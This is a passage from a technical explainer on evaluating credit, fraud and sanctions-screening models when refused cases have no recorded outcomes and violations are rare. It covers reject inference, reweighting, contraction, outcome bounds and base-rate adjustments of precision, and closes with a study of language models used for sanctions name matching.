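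Banasik and Crook also measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which depends less on how many people repay. AUC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. For the model built on the safest group, AUC was 0.865 within that group and 0.782 across all applicants.

### Loans approved without scoring

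Kozodoi and colleagues worked with Monedo, which made small consumer loans in Spain. Monedo granted 1,967 loans without scoring the applicants, to build an unbiased test set. Its data for 2013 to 2019 also include 39,579 loans that it approved after scoring and 18,047 applications that it refused. A loan counted as bad if the borrower was behind on payments for at least three months in a row. By that definition, 39% of the scored loans and 66% of the unscored ones went bad.

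The scorecard's choices among the applicants in the data can't fully explain that difference. Even if every refused applicant had defaulted, the bad rate across all the scored applications would have been only 58%. Monedo historically accepted only 20% to 40% of applicants, so the data may leave out many refusals.

Before turning to the real loans, the researchers simulated a lender so that they knew whether every applicant would have repaid. In each of 500 rounds, the simulated lender accepted the applicants with the lowest predicted risk, observed their repayments and retrained its scorecard on the results. When the researchers tested the scorecard on accepted applicants, they estimated a bad rate of 1.4% among the people it would approve. The actual rate, measured on a representative sample of applicants, was about 21%.

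Both figures are averages over policies that approve the best 20% to 40% of the people in the test. This explains part of the gap, because the best 30% of people who have already passed a scorecard are a much safer group than the best 30% of everyone who applies. A lender that plans its acceptance rate from a test on past borrowers makes the same mistake of treating the two groups as equally safe.

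The researchers trained a scorecard on accepted applicants in Monedo's data and estimated its performance in several ways. They then compared each estimate with the scorecard's actual performance on the unscored loans.

| Evaluation method | How it works | Typical error in AUC | Typical error in bad rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore refused applicants | Tests the scorecard on accepted applicants only | 0.123 | 3.6 points |
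| Reweighting | Counts accepted applicants more heavily if people like them are underrepresented among past loans | 0.128 | 3.2 points |
| Doubly robust estimation | Combines such weights with a model that predicts the missing results | Not available | 11.7 points |
| Bayesian evaluation | Fills in refused applicants' outcomes by chance, according to their estimated risk | 0.011 | 1.3 points |

The typical error here is the root-mean-square error, which doesn't show whether the estimates were too high or too low, but Kozodoi and colleagues describe the estimates from accepted applicants as too optimistic. The scorecard's actual AUC was about 0.80, so an overestimate of 0.123 would make it appear to be about 0.92, which would be exceptionally good.

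Ignoring refused applicants put the estimated bad rate off by 3.6 points, when the actual rate was about 24%. That error is still enough to disrupt a lender's budget, but it is far smaller than the simulated gap of nearly 20 points, which shouldn't be taken as typical of real lenders.

Reweighting hardly helped, and it made the AUC estimate slightly worse. It gives more weight to accepted applicants who resemble the refused ones, but it can't supply repayment records for kinds of people the lender never accepted.

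Bayesian evaluation includes refused applicants when testing a scorecard. It takes each refused applicant's default risk from a scorecard the lender used in the past and draws an outcome at random with that probability. It calculates the performance of the scorecard being tested on accepted and refused applicants together, and repeats the process with new draws until the average settles.

In the 600-applicant example, suppose the old scorecard gave the 100 refused applicants an average default risk of 20%. Each round would add about 20 defaults to the 20 observed ones, so the estimated rate would be 40 in 600, or 6.7%, which is much closer to the true 7.5% than the 4% in the records. But if loan officers had refused these people because of court judgments, which the scorecard did not include, the scorecard might have given them an average risk of only 4%. The estimated rate for all 600 applicants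 would then be 4%, the same as in the records.

Kozodoi and colleagues tested this weakness by letting a hidden characteristic override more and more of the simulated lender's decisions. The Bayesian estimates became less accurate but stayed closer to the truth than estimates from accepted applicants alone. Even without overrides, their typical error in the bad rate was still 9 points, compared with 20 for estimates from accepted applicants alone.

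The researchers tested their own Bayesian method on one lender, in a market where most unscreened borrowers failed to repay. A bank with few defaults would need to run its own comparison. There is no comparable evidence for sanctions or export licensing, and most organisations in those fields have no old risk score from which to estimate the missing outcomes.

### Reject inference

Most research on refused applicants concerns how to train models rather than how to test them. The usual approach is reject inference, which means guessing how refused applicants would have repaid and adding them to the training data. Some lenders label all of them as defaulters. Others use a method called hard cutoff augmentation, in which they apply a model built on accepted applicants to the refused ones and label those above a certain risk as defaulters. In parceling, the lender groups refused applicants by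 score and assigns defaults at random within each group, usually at a higher rate than among accepted applicants with similar scores. Lenders also use proxies, such as an applicant's record on other debts.

Specialists disagree about whether these methods work. *Reject Inference* (2025), a conference abstract, describes some who attribute any benefit to chance and others who report moderate gains.

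The Monedo results suggest that accounting for refused applicants improves a scorecard only modestly. On the unscored loans, a scorecard trained only on accepted applicants had an AUC of 0.798. Labelling every refused applicant as a defaulter reduced it to 0.668, while parceling and reweighting each raised it to about 0.804. The researchers' own method had the highest AUC, 0.817. It labels only refused applicants whose likely outcome is fairly clear and who are neither very similar to accepted applicants nor very different from them. It reduced the bad rate among approved loans from 23.9% to 22.1%.

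Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that better testing adds more profit than better training. Their training method adds $2.97 per loan, while using Bayesian evaluation to decide what share of applicants to accept adds $29.27. Both estimates are for an average loan of $375 and assume that the lender loses half of what a defaulter owes.

Barakova, Glennon and Palvia reach a compatible result in *Sample selection bias in acquisition credit scoring models*, using a nationally representative sample of credit bureau records. Ignoring refused applicants made default forecasts considerably less accurate but had little effect on how well the scores ranked people. Selective labels may therefore matter less to a lender that only needs to rank applicants than to one that needs to know how many will default.

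Reweighting the training data can make a model worse. When Banasik and Crook reweighted the model built on the safest fifth of applicants, its AUC across all applicants fell from 0.782 to 0.736. The method gives the most weight to accepted applicants who look on paper like people the lender would refuse. The training data included 167 of them, weighted to represent 5,157 refused applicants. But 90% of the 167 repaid, compared with 61% of the refused applicants.

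More elaborate methods try to handle outcomes that are missing not at random. Many need a shadow variable, which is a recorded fact that predicts default but played no part in the lender's decision. In 2013 Bücker and co-authors used the number of months at the current address as a shadow variable in a study of a German bank that had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants. Bücker has now reanalysed the data and found that this number had almost no influence on the bank's decisions but also almost no bearing on default. None of the 13 characteristics in the bank's scorecard met both requirements.

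Bücker proves that we should expect this. If a lender accepts people according to the best default score it can build, any fact that improves the score also affects who gets a loan. The exception is a fact that helps predict default in a way the score can't represent. For example, both low and high values of a characteristic may signal danger, which a score limited to straight-line effects can't capture.

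Lenders seldom have outcomes for refused applicants, so they often judge these methods on accepted ones, which brings back the original problem. In *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019) trained a series of models with different settings and ranked them by AUC, once on accepted applicants and once on an unbiased sample. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.013, so the first was practically useless for predicting the second. The models were all of one type, and models that similar may be hard to rank on any test, but developers use such tests to choose between settings.

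The error can also grow over time, because each model determines which outcomes the next one learns from. In *The Illusion of Improvement*, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) simulated lenders that repeatedly retrain their models and use reject inference to estimate the missing outcomes. Across three real-world datasets, they found that accuracy could rise while recall for defaulters collapsed, so a lender that tracked only accuracy would conclude that its model was improving. Approving a small share of the applicants the model would refuse was enough to expose the problem.

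## Correcting accuracy estimates with existing records

An organisation that can't gather new outcomes has to correct its estimates with the records it already has. Statisticians have developed several ways to do this, each of which relies on an assumption to make up for the missing outcomes. A lender might assume that applications were assigned to loan officers at random, or that the files contain everything relevant that the officers knew. Without any assumptions, the lender's records give only a range for the true default rate, often one too wide to use.

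### Comparing lenient and strict reviewers

*The Selective Labels Problem*, by Lakkaraju and colleagues, introduced a method called contraction, which relies on some reviewers approving more cases than others. Suppose a lender hands out applications to its loan officers at random. The most lenient officer approves 800 of 1,000 applications, and 80 of those borrowers default. A stricter officer approves 700 of another 1,000, and 63 default. The lender can then test a model in four steps:

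1. It takes the 800 loans that the lenient officer approved, because it knows how all of them turned out.
2. The model ranks the 800 borrowers by risk without access to their repayment records.
3. The lender removes the 100 borrowers whom the model considers riskiest, which leaves 700, as many as the strict officer approved.
4. It counts the defaults among the remaining 700 and compares them with the strict officer's 63.

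If 30 of the 100 removed borrowers had defaulted, 50 defaults remain. The model has matched the strict officer's approval rate with 13 fewer defaults, and the lender hasn't had to guess any outcomes. (With numbers this small the difference could easily be luck, so a real comparison would need several thousand applications.)

Random assignment makes the comparison fair because both officers see the same mix of applicants. If the lenient officer dealt with long-standing customers and the strict one with new ones, the model would look better than it is because its cases were easier.

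The result applies only to a model that screens applicants the lenient officer has already approved. The officer had refused 200 people, some of them perhaps because of court judgments that their files don't mention. A model that replaced the officer might approve those people, and contraction can't show how they would repay. It also can't test a model that approves more than 80% of applicants.

The best-known application of contraction is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues. It covers about 758,000 defendants in New York City. Judges released roughly 74% of them before trial. A defendant's judge depended largely on the courthouse and the day, so strict and lenient judges handled similar people. By this method, the model did better than the stricter judges.

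The study's headline figures come from a broader simulation, for which the researchers also had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved. In that simulation, the model reduced failures to appear in court by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing failures to appear. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear, a finding that needed no correction.

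Economists have also used differences between judges to estimate the risk of all defendants, including those in jail. They plot misconduct against each judge's release rate and extend the trend to a hypothetical judge who releases nearly everyone. A lender could do the same with its loan officers, but the estimate would depend on how the trend continues beyond its most lenient officer.

Such methods are still often tested on court data. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes newer techniques by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who also demonstrated them on criminal justice data.

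### Where screening cases reach reviewers by chance

Contraction could work for a lender whose staff take applications from a common queue. It won't work if senior staff get the large or awkward loans, or if one scorecard decides everything, because then there are no lenient and strict reviewers to compare.

Payment fraud is similarly difficult because a bank usually applies the same automated rules to every payment. The closest equivalent to a lenient reviewer is a period when the bank set a looser threshold. But fraudsters may have behaved differently then, in which case the bank would be comparing different kinds of payments.

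Sanctions analysts often work from a shared queue, but nobody learns whether the alerts they discounted were true matches. A bank could still test a model on the escalated alerts by running contraction in reverse. Suppose the most cautious analyst escalates 100 of 1,000 alerts, and investigators confirm 10 listed people among them. A less cautious analyst escalates 60 of another 1,000, and investigators confirm 7. The bank then has the model choose 60 of the cautious analyst's 100. If those 60 include 9 of the 10 listed people, the model has found two more than the second analyst for the same amount of investigation. The bank still wouldn't know about listed people in the alerts that the cautious analyst discounted.

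Export licensing is the least suitable of the four. Officers tend to specialise in particular goods, so applications aren't assigned at random, and several departments contribute to a single decision. The Bureau of Industry and Security also checks too few shipments to compare the outcomes of different officers' approvals.

### Reweighting and doubly robust estimation

Reweighting doesn't need several reviewers. It counts an accepted applicant more heavily if the lender usually refused people with similar files. In the example of a new scorecard that would accept 600 applicants, the lender had accepted 500 of them and refused 100. The estimated default rate is:

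(1/n) × Σ AᵢDᵢ / e(Xᵢ)

Here n is 600, Aᵢ is 1 if the lender accepted applicant i and 0 otherwise, and Dᵢ is 1 if the applicant defaulted. The term e(Xᵢ) is the probability that the lender accepted an applicant with recorded details Xᵢ.

Suppose 120 of the 600 applicants had recently changed jobs. The lender accepted 20 of them, 5 of whom defaulted, and refused the other 100. It accepted all 480 other applicants, 15 of whom defaulted. A job changer had a one in six chance of acceptance, so each accepted job changer counts as six people. The weighted number of defaults is 5 × 6 + 15 = 45, which divided by 600 gives the true default rate of 7.5%.

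The lender is using only 20 people to draw conclusions about 100 who are missing from the data, so a few defaults more or less by chance can shift the estimate. If 4 of the 20 had defaulted, the estimate would be 6.5%, and if 6 had, it would be 8.5%.

A lender could instead fit a model m(X) that predicts default from the recorded details, and average its predictions over all 600 applicants. Doubly robust estimation combines this prediction with reweighting:

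(1/n) × Σ [ m(Xᵢ) + (Aᵢ / e(Xᵢ)) × (Dᵢ − m(Xᵢ)) ]

The second part of the formula adds a weighted correction based on how the predictions differ from the outcomes of accepted applicants. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that 10% of job changers default but is right about everyone else. It predicts 12 defaults among the 120 job changers and 15 among the others, or 27 in total. Among the 20 accepted job changers, it predicted 2 defaults, but 5 occurred. Each of the three extra defaults counts six times, which adds 18 and raises the estimated total to 45.

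The total is also 45 if the predictions are right but the weights are wrong, because there is then no average error among the accepted applicants to correct. Statisticians call the method doubly robust because it needs only one of its two models to be right, though the estimate can be wrong if both are.

Neither method can correct for facts missing from the files. If the lender refused people because of court judgments that it didn't record, any weighting of accepted applicants with similar records would understate the refused applicants' risk.

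The correction can fail even when the files are complete. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that standard corrections often can't deal with selective labels even when there are no hidden factors. If a lender refused every job changer, e(X) would be zero for all of them. The formula would then divide by zero, and there would be no outcomes from accepted job changers to use.

### When reviewers know more than the model

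Hidden information can make an estimate inaccurate and, worse, cause a model to learn to rank cases in the wrong order. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* illustrates this with heart disease. Doctors confirm some heart conditions only through an invasive test, and they choose whom to test partly based on symptoms that don't appear on an electrocardiogram.

In an invented example, 1,000 patients have normal ECGs, and 50 of them have a condition that an ECG can't detect. Doctors test 45 of the 50 because of their symptoms, along with 95 of the other 950. The condition is present in 32% of the 140 tested patients, but in only 5 of the 860 untested patients, or 0.6%. A model trained on the tested patients will associate a normal ECG with high risk. Reweighting by the ECG would produce the same error, because it would apply the 32% rate to all 1,000 patients, when the true rate is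 5%.

The researchers trained three ECG models on patients who had undergone the invasive test. The models' AUC was 0.740 to 0.770 among tested patients but 0.381 to 0.478 among untested patients, which is worse than guessing. The diagnosis was unknown for untested patients, so the researchers used serious heart events within 30 days instead. This change may explain some of the fall, but models trained only on conditions that show clearly on an ECG still achieved 0.680 to 0.709.

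Sanctions screening could produce the same pattern. If an analyst escalates an ordinary-looking alert because of a phone call from a colleague, the records will associate ordinary-looking alerts with confirmed matches. A model trained on those investigations would give misleading results for the ordinary-looking alerts that nobody escalated.

### Correcting for a different population as well

Organisations often use a model on a population that differs from the one in their records. A lender may enter a new region, for example, or a bank may buy a model that its vendor tested elsewhere. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, correct for missing outcomes and a changed population together. Their basic formula multiplies two weights:

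true error in the new population = average over old cases of [pₜ(X) / pₛ(X)] × [A / e(X)] × L

L is the model's error on a case, and A and e(X) are defined as before. The ratio pₜ(X) / pₛ(X) is how common a type of case is in the new population (t) relative to the old one (s).

The same weights can estimate a default rate if L is 1 for each default. Suppose job changers were 20% of the old applicants but are 40% of applicants in the new region. Each accepted job changer now counts twelve times instead of six, and everyone else counts 0.75 times. The estimated default rate rises from 7.5% to 11.9%. For this calculation, the lender needs files from the new region but not repayment records.

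Ulichney and Coston turned the formula into a doubly robust estimator and tested it on US intensive-care records covering more than 200,000 admissions. They trained a model on patients from one hospital and estimated its error at three others, whose patients differed in age and ethnicity. To know the model's true error, they simulated the patients' outcomes, then hid more and more of them for older patients, who had the highest risk.

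Their estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals. Methods that corrected only for missing outcomes, or only for the change in population, gave misleading estimates. But a method with only one of the corrections had about the same typical error at two of the hospitals, and the results for the third were too uncertain to show which method was best.

The researchers also ran the estimator on real laboratory results, which exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. The methods often disagreed on this data, and nobody could tell which was right because the other patients' results were unknown. An organisation that applies these corrections to its own records will have the same problem.

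The formula requires four assumptions. In further simulations, Ulichney and Coston broke them one at a time.

| Assumption | Can the records test it? | What happened when it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Among cases with the same recorded details, those with known outcomes resemble those without | Not directly | Every method became increasingly biased; the new estimator and simple reweighting did best while the violation was mild or moderate |
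| Cases with the same recorded details turn out the same way in both populations | Not directly | Every method became increasingly biased; the new estimator and simple reweighting did best |
| Every type of case had some chance of a recorded outcome | Partly | The new estimator stayed unbiased |
| No type of case is vastly more common in the new population than in the old | Partly, by comparing the files | The new estimator was the least biased and had the lowest typical error |

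The estimator therefore worked best on problems an organisation might notice in its files and worst on the two it can't see there. Both of these hidden problems are plausible in screening, since reviewers act on unrecorded information and a payment pattern that was harmless last year may be a sign of fraud this year. Ulichney and Coston's experiments used medical and simulated data, so they don't show how large the resulting errors would be in lending or sanctions screening.

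### What the records show without assumptions

A lender that isn't willing to assume anything about the 100 refused applicants can still work out the best and worst cases. It knows of 20 defaults among the 500 it accepted. If none of the other 100 would have defaulted, the rate for all 600 is 20 in 600, or 3.3%. If all of them would have, it is 120 in 600, or 20%. In general, if s is the share of cases with hidden outcomes and r is the default rate among the rest:

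(1 − s)r ≤ true default rate ≤ (1 − s)r + s

This range is always s wide, here 16.7 percentage points. More records of accepted applicants would make r more precise, but they wouldn't narrow the range unless they also reduced the hidden share.

Even a wide range can make a decision clearer. The rival scorecard accepts 600 people with known outcomes, 30 of whom defaulted. The new scorecard is better if fewer than 10 of the 100 applicants it accepts with unknown outcomes would default, and worse if more than 10 would. Managers can debate or investigate whether the number is above or below 10 more easily than they can debate which statistical correction to trust.

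The range can be much wider for recall, because violations are rare. Suppose a bank has 1,000 sanctions alerts. Analysts escalated 30, and investigators confirmed that 10 of those involved listed people. A new model flags 9 of the 10, so its recall appears to be 90%. But if just 10 of the 970 alerts that analysts dismissed also involved listed people, the model's true recall could be anywhere from 45% to 95%, depending on how many of those 10 it flags.

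Organisations can narrow the range by making a limited assumption about what reviewers knew. Suppose all 600 loan applicants have similar files, and the lender assumes that its reviewers were at most twice as likely to accept an applicant who would repay as one who would default. Then at most 26 of the 100 refused applicants would default, and the range narrows to 3.3% to 7.7%.

If the lender chose a limit of 1.65 instead of two, the upper end of the range would fall to 6.3%. The true rate in this example is 7.5%, because people who would repay were 1.95 times as likely to have been accepted. The narrower range would look more informative but exclude the true rate, and the lender could not detect the mistake from its records.

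Comparing two models can require fewer assumptions than measuring either one. Suppose two scorecards would both accept the same 100 refused applicants, whose outcomes are unknown. Each would also accept 500 people with known outcomes, of whom 20 defaulted for scorecard A and 35 for scorecard B. Depending on how many of the 100 would default, A's default rate is between 3.3% and 20%, and B's is between 5.8% and 22.5%. Although these ranges overlap, A always has 15 fewer defaults than B, because the same 100 people add the same number of defaults to both.

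*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) applies this reasoning to a much larger problem, calculating the frontier between accuracy and fairness. This frontier consists of the models that nobody can improve for one group without losing accuracy for another or making the results less fair. Calculating it requires comparing the current model with every possible alternative, using the same hidden outcomes for both models in each comparison.

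The paper derives the tightest possible range for the frontier without making assumptions about how reviewers chose cases. This result applies when accuracy means the share of correct classifications and fairness means similar rates of favourable decisions across groups. If the records show that the current model is not on the frontier, the method constructs an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. A regulator could therefore learn that a better model exists without learning how accurate either model is.

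The range narrows to a single value only if outcomes are missing at random and every type of case had a reasonable chance of having its outcome recorded. The October 2026 draft does not apply the method to real data, so nobody has yet shown how wide the range would be for an actual lender.

### A German bank's missing repayments

Bücker's reanalysis of 9,780 applications to a German bank shows how these difficulties can combine in real records. The bank accepted 4,000 applicants, of whom 169 defaulted. Estimates published in 2013 had corrected for the refused applicants. Bücker reproduces almost all of these estimates but argues that the data could never have supported the correction.

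The bank accepted 63.4% of existing customers but only 6.5% of new ones, so each new customer with a loan has to represent many without one. The largest weight was 307. Such uneven weights make the estimate less precise. Statisticians measure this loss by the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would give an equally precise estimate. For this bank it was 342, although 4,000 people had received loans. Under the 2013 model, which allows for information outside the files, it was 154.

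Leaving out the new customers would raise the effective sample size to about 1,950 and reduce the largest weight to 50. But it would also discard the 3,872 applicants whose repayment the bank knows least about.

The records also fit very different accounts of how the bank made its decisions, and a larger sample wouldn't necessarily solve that. The 2013 estimate implied that, among applicants with the same recorded details, the odds of acceptance were about 939 times higher for someone who would repay than for someone who would default. Bücker's recalculated 95% range runs from 1.6 times to about 630,000 times, and even that range may not be reliable.

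At the bottom of that range, the bank's staff would have known little that wasn't in the files, and the applicants they refused would be ordinary risks. At the top, the staff could tell almost perfectly who would default, and the refused applicants would be nearly certain to default. The 2013 study's shadow variable, months at the current address, was too weak to tell these cases apart, and Bücker found no usable shadow variable in LendingClub's 1.8 million applications from 2014.

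Bücker then examined what the bank could still conclude about its 5,908 existing-customer applications if hidden information had only a limited influence. Nine effects in the scorecard had looked statistically significant among accepted applicants. If people who would repay were up to 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as similar people who would default, only one of the nine effects, that of being in the lowest credit bureau class, still had a clear direction at the 95% level.

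Some lenders' records are more informative than others. A bank that accepted a reasonable share of every type of applicant, and whose staff seldom overrode the scorecard, would need smaller weights to correct its accuracy estimate, and its past decisions would depend less on information missing from its records.

### Corrections that raise accuracy and lower recall

In Scarone and Baeza-Yates's retraining simulations, reject inference could raise accuracy while recall for defaulters fell sharply. This can happen because most borrowers repay. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants would default. A model that refuses 300 people, including 140 of the defaulters, has 78% accuracy and 70% recall. If a retrained version refuses only 50 people, 40 of them defaulters, accuracy rises to 83% and recall falls to 20%.

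Accuracy doesn't always rise as such models develop. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025), in *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, found that it fell slightly in models with survival bias, which arises when a lender learns only from the applicants it accepted. A lender therefore can't tell from a rise or fall in accuracy whether the missing outcomes of rejected applicants are harming its model.

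Scarone and Baeza-Yates's retraining result shows that a correction can make decisions worse. Bücker makes a more fundamental criticism of reject inference, arguing that the bank's data couldn't determine what the correction should be.

Some developers report gains from reject inference, but those gains can depend on the measure used. *Balancing Performance and Inclusion* tested a method that labels refused applicants only when its prediction has high confidence and the applicant isn't an outlier. The paper reports a trade-off, on a large real-world dataset, between standard predictive accuracy and a measure designed for reject inference. A lender that chose by standard accuracy alone could pass over the method that handles refused applicants best.

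In payment fraud, *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* used newer models' risk scores to learn from payments that an older system had blocked. In a four-month out-of-time test, this raised precision weighted by payment value by an average of 3.36 percentage points compared with learning from approved payments alone. But the paper warns against treating inferences about blocked payments as true labels. A bank that tested a model against those scores would be measuring how well one model agrees with another.

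## Rare violations and what test scores mean at real frequencies

Even a bank that knew the true status of every past case could misread its test scores, because violations are much rarer in practice than in most test sets. A system can score nearly perfectly on a test with equal numbers of violations and legitimate cases, then raise a thousand false alarms for every violation it catches when screening ordinary payments.

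### From recall and false alarms to precision

Suppose a bank screens one million payments, ten of which involve a sanctioned party. Its system has 99% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. On average, it flags 9.9 of those ten payments and 1% of the other 999,990. Analysts therefore receive about 10,000 alerts, of which about ten are real, so precision is roughly 0.1%.

Bayes' rule gives the general formula. With θ for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-alarm rate:

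precision = θr / (θr + (1 − θ)f)

The top of the fraction is the share of all payments that are violations and get flagged. The bottom is the share of all payments that get flagged for any reason.

| Base rate | Precision with 99% recall and 1% false alarms | Precision with 99% recall and 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 50% |
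| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% |

The first row describes a half-and-half test set, where the bank's system has 99% precision. The last row describes its payments.

As in the earlier example of 1,000 alerts, a program that cleared everything would be more accurate. It would classify 99.999% of the payments correctly, compared with 99% for the bank's system.

When violations are this rare, precision depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate. Raising recall from 99% to 100% would catch only 0.1 more matches per million payments, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would remove 9,000 false alerts. For half the alerts to be real, the system could flag only about 1 in 100,000 legitimate payments.

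The system can still be useful despite its low precision, because about one alert in 1,000 is a match, compared with one in 100,000 among all payments, and analysts can leave 99% of payments alone. Whether finding ten matches justifies 10,000 reviews depends on how serious a missed match would be. But a manager who expected 99% of alerts to be real, as in the test, would have hired far too few analysts.

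Computer security researchers have known about this problem for decades. In 2000 Stefan Axelsson argued that network intrusion detectors need a very low false-alarm rate, because nearly all network activity is harmless. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that most machine-learning detectors still raised false alarms on roughly 1 in 100 harmless events, and only rare exceptions got as low as 1 in 1,000. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) lists the base-rate fallacy among the field's common pitfalls.

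### How rare real matches are

Ten matches per million is an invented figure, but sanctions screening in the European Union seems to produce numbers of that kind. *The Instant Payment Regulation and EU restricted party screening*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, quotes EU lawmakers as saying that "the large majority" of flagged transactions do not involve a sanctioned party. Payment firms had told EU officials that as many as 99.8% of their alerts were false, which leaves as few as two real matches per thousand alerts.

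Eleven firms also reported what share of cross-border instant payments they had rejected because of such alerts. The shares ranged from 0.4% to 9.4% and averaged 3.5%. If 3.5% of payments raise an alert and 0.2% of alerts are real, there are about 70 confirmed matches per million payments. The lowest and highest rejection rates would give 8 and 188 per million. These estimates are rough because the firms estimated their own error rates, and nobody can count the matches that raised no alert.

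The base rate also depends on where in the process a system works. There might be 70 true matches per million payments, but 2,000 per million alerts once those payments have been screened. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a system that screens every payment would have a precision of at most 0.7%, and one that reviews only the alerts would have a precision of at most 17%.

Rarity is much less of a problem for lenders, because defaults ranged from about 4% of loans at the German bank Bücker studied to 39% of Monedo's scored loans.

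### ROC curves and precision-recall curves

Most models give each case a score, and the organisation chooses a threshold above which it raises an alert. A ROC curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. Recall depends only on the violations in the test, and the false-alarm rate only on the legitimate cases. Adding ten times as many legitimate cases of the same kind therefore does not change the curve or the area under it (AUC).

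A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall instead. Precision mixes the two groups, so this curve falls as violations become rarer.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, showed the difference with simulated scores. Among 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative cases, one threshold identified 500 positives and produced 160 false alarms, so about three-quarters of the flagged cases were real. With 10,000 negatives, the ROC curve was the same, but the same point on it meant 1,600 false alarms, and only about a quarter of the flagged cases were real.

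They also compared five programs that search for microRNA genes, using 13,555 candidates from a worm's genome, of which 111 were real. RNAmicro had the highest AUC, 0.886, but the area under its precision-recall curve was only 0.054. Random guessing would score about 0.008 on that measure, because the expected score equals the base rate. RNAmicro was therefore far better than chance, but most of its predictions would still be wrong. MiRFinder had a lower AUC, 0.772, but nearly twice the precision-recall area.

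The rarity of violations is not enough reason to prefer the precision-recall area to AUC. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove that the two measures weight improvements differently. Suppose a model ranks a legitimate payment just above a violation, and a developer corrects the order. AUC rises by the same amount wherever the pair is in the ranking, while the precision-recall area rises more if the pair is near the top.

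This makes the precision-recall area suitable for a fraud team that can investigate only the 200 most suspicious payments each day. It is less suitable for sanctions screening, where the dangerous error is giving a listed person a low score. McDermott and colleagues argue that if misses are much worse than false alarms, a measure should favour corrections among low scores, however rare violations are.

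Choosing models by the area under the precision-recall curve can favour groups with a higher base rate. In one simulation, 5% of cases in one group and 1% in another were positive. Repeatedly choosing the change that most increased the overall area improved the ranking within the first group and worsened it within the second. On four real datasets, the effect appeared where the groups' base rates differed more, but results were mixed where the rates were similar.

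Both areas average over thresholds that an organisation will never use. Once a bank has chosen its threshold, it can instead report recall at that threshold and the number of alerts to expect each day.

### Converting a test score to a real base rate

Testers often add violations to a test set because a random sample of payments would contain hardly any. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) warns that precision measured on such a set is too high and recommends adjusting it to the real base rate.

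The adjustment follows from Bayes' rule. For every false alarm there are θr / ((1 − θ)f) true alerts. If recall and the false-alarm rate are the same in the test and in use, only the part with θ changes. With p and θ for live precision and base rate, and pₜ and θₜ for those in the test:

p / (1 − p) = [pₜ / (1 − pₜ)] × [θ / (1 − θ)] ÷ [θₜ / (1 − θₜ)]

In the half-and-half test, the bank's system raised 99 true alerts for each false one. Live payments include 10 violations for every 999,990 legitimate cases. Multiplying 99 by 10/999,990 gives about 0.001, or about one true alert for every 1,000 false ones, the same result as before.

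A different base rate can also change which model looks best. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) makes this point about precision-recall measures. In an invented example, model A has 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, while model B has 60% recall and a 0.1% false-alarm rate. They can be compared by F1 score, a common measure that takes the harmonic mean of precision and recall and is high only if both are high. A scores higher when half the test cases are violations (0.94 to 0.75), but B scores higher when 1 in 1,000 is (0.46 to 0.15).

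The two papers differ on how to build the test set. The 2018 paper advises testers to match the real proportions as closely as they can, and to adjust the results where they can't. The 2020 paper says that altering a test set to match is not the best practice. Screening offers a practical reason to agree with the 2020 paper, because matching a base rate of 1 in 100,000 would usually mean discarding most of the known violations, which are the scarcest cases in the test.

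The conversion can go wrong even with the right base rate. If a system raises no false alarms in the test, the formula gives 100% precision at any base rate. Yet a system with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% has a 37% chance of raising none on 1,000 legitimate cases, and would raise 1,000 false alarms per million legitimate payments. A bank can avoid this problem without labeling any payments, by running the system on a million recent ones. Nearly all of them are legitimate, so the share the system flags is almost exactly its false-alarm rate.

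The conversion also assumes that legitimate cases are as hard to recognise in the test as in live work. If the legitimate cases in the test are mostly near-matches, the test will overstate the false-alarm rate for ordinary payments, and if they are mostly people chosen at random, it will understate the rate for an alert queue.

### The Federal Reserve study of sanctions screening

Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, tested language models on a half-and-half set. The authors, who work at the Federal Reserve Board but write in their own names, took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from the US sanctions lists, covering ten countries. They paired each of these 689 entries with four others:

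- an identical copy;
- a close variant that should match, such as "Havin Bank Ltd" for "Havin Bank Limited";
- a close variant that should not match, such as "Haven Banking Co.";
- an unrelated name or address.

This produced 2,756 pairs, half of them matches. The researchers had GPT-4o write the close variants in small batches, which they reviewed. They then had four larger and four smaller language models, from the Claude, Llama, Mistral and Nova families, score each pair from 0 to 100. They compared the models with fuzzy matching, a method banks commonly use that measures how similar two strings of characters are.

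Across thresholds from 80 to 95, the larger models raised on average 92% fewer false alarms than the best fuzzy method and detected 11% more matches. The smaller models cut false alarms by 80% and detected about as many matches as the larger ones. Against the average fuzzy method, the gain in detection was 40% on raw text but fell to about 17% once abbreviations such as "Ltd" and "Rd" were standardised.

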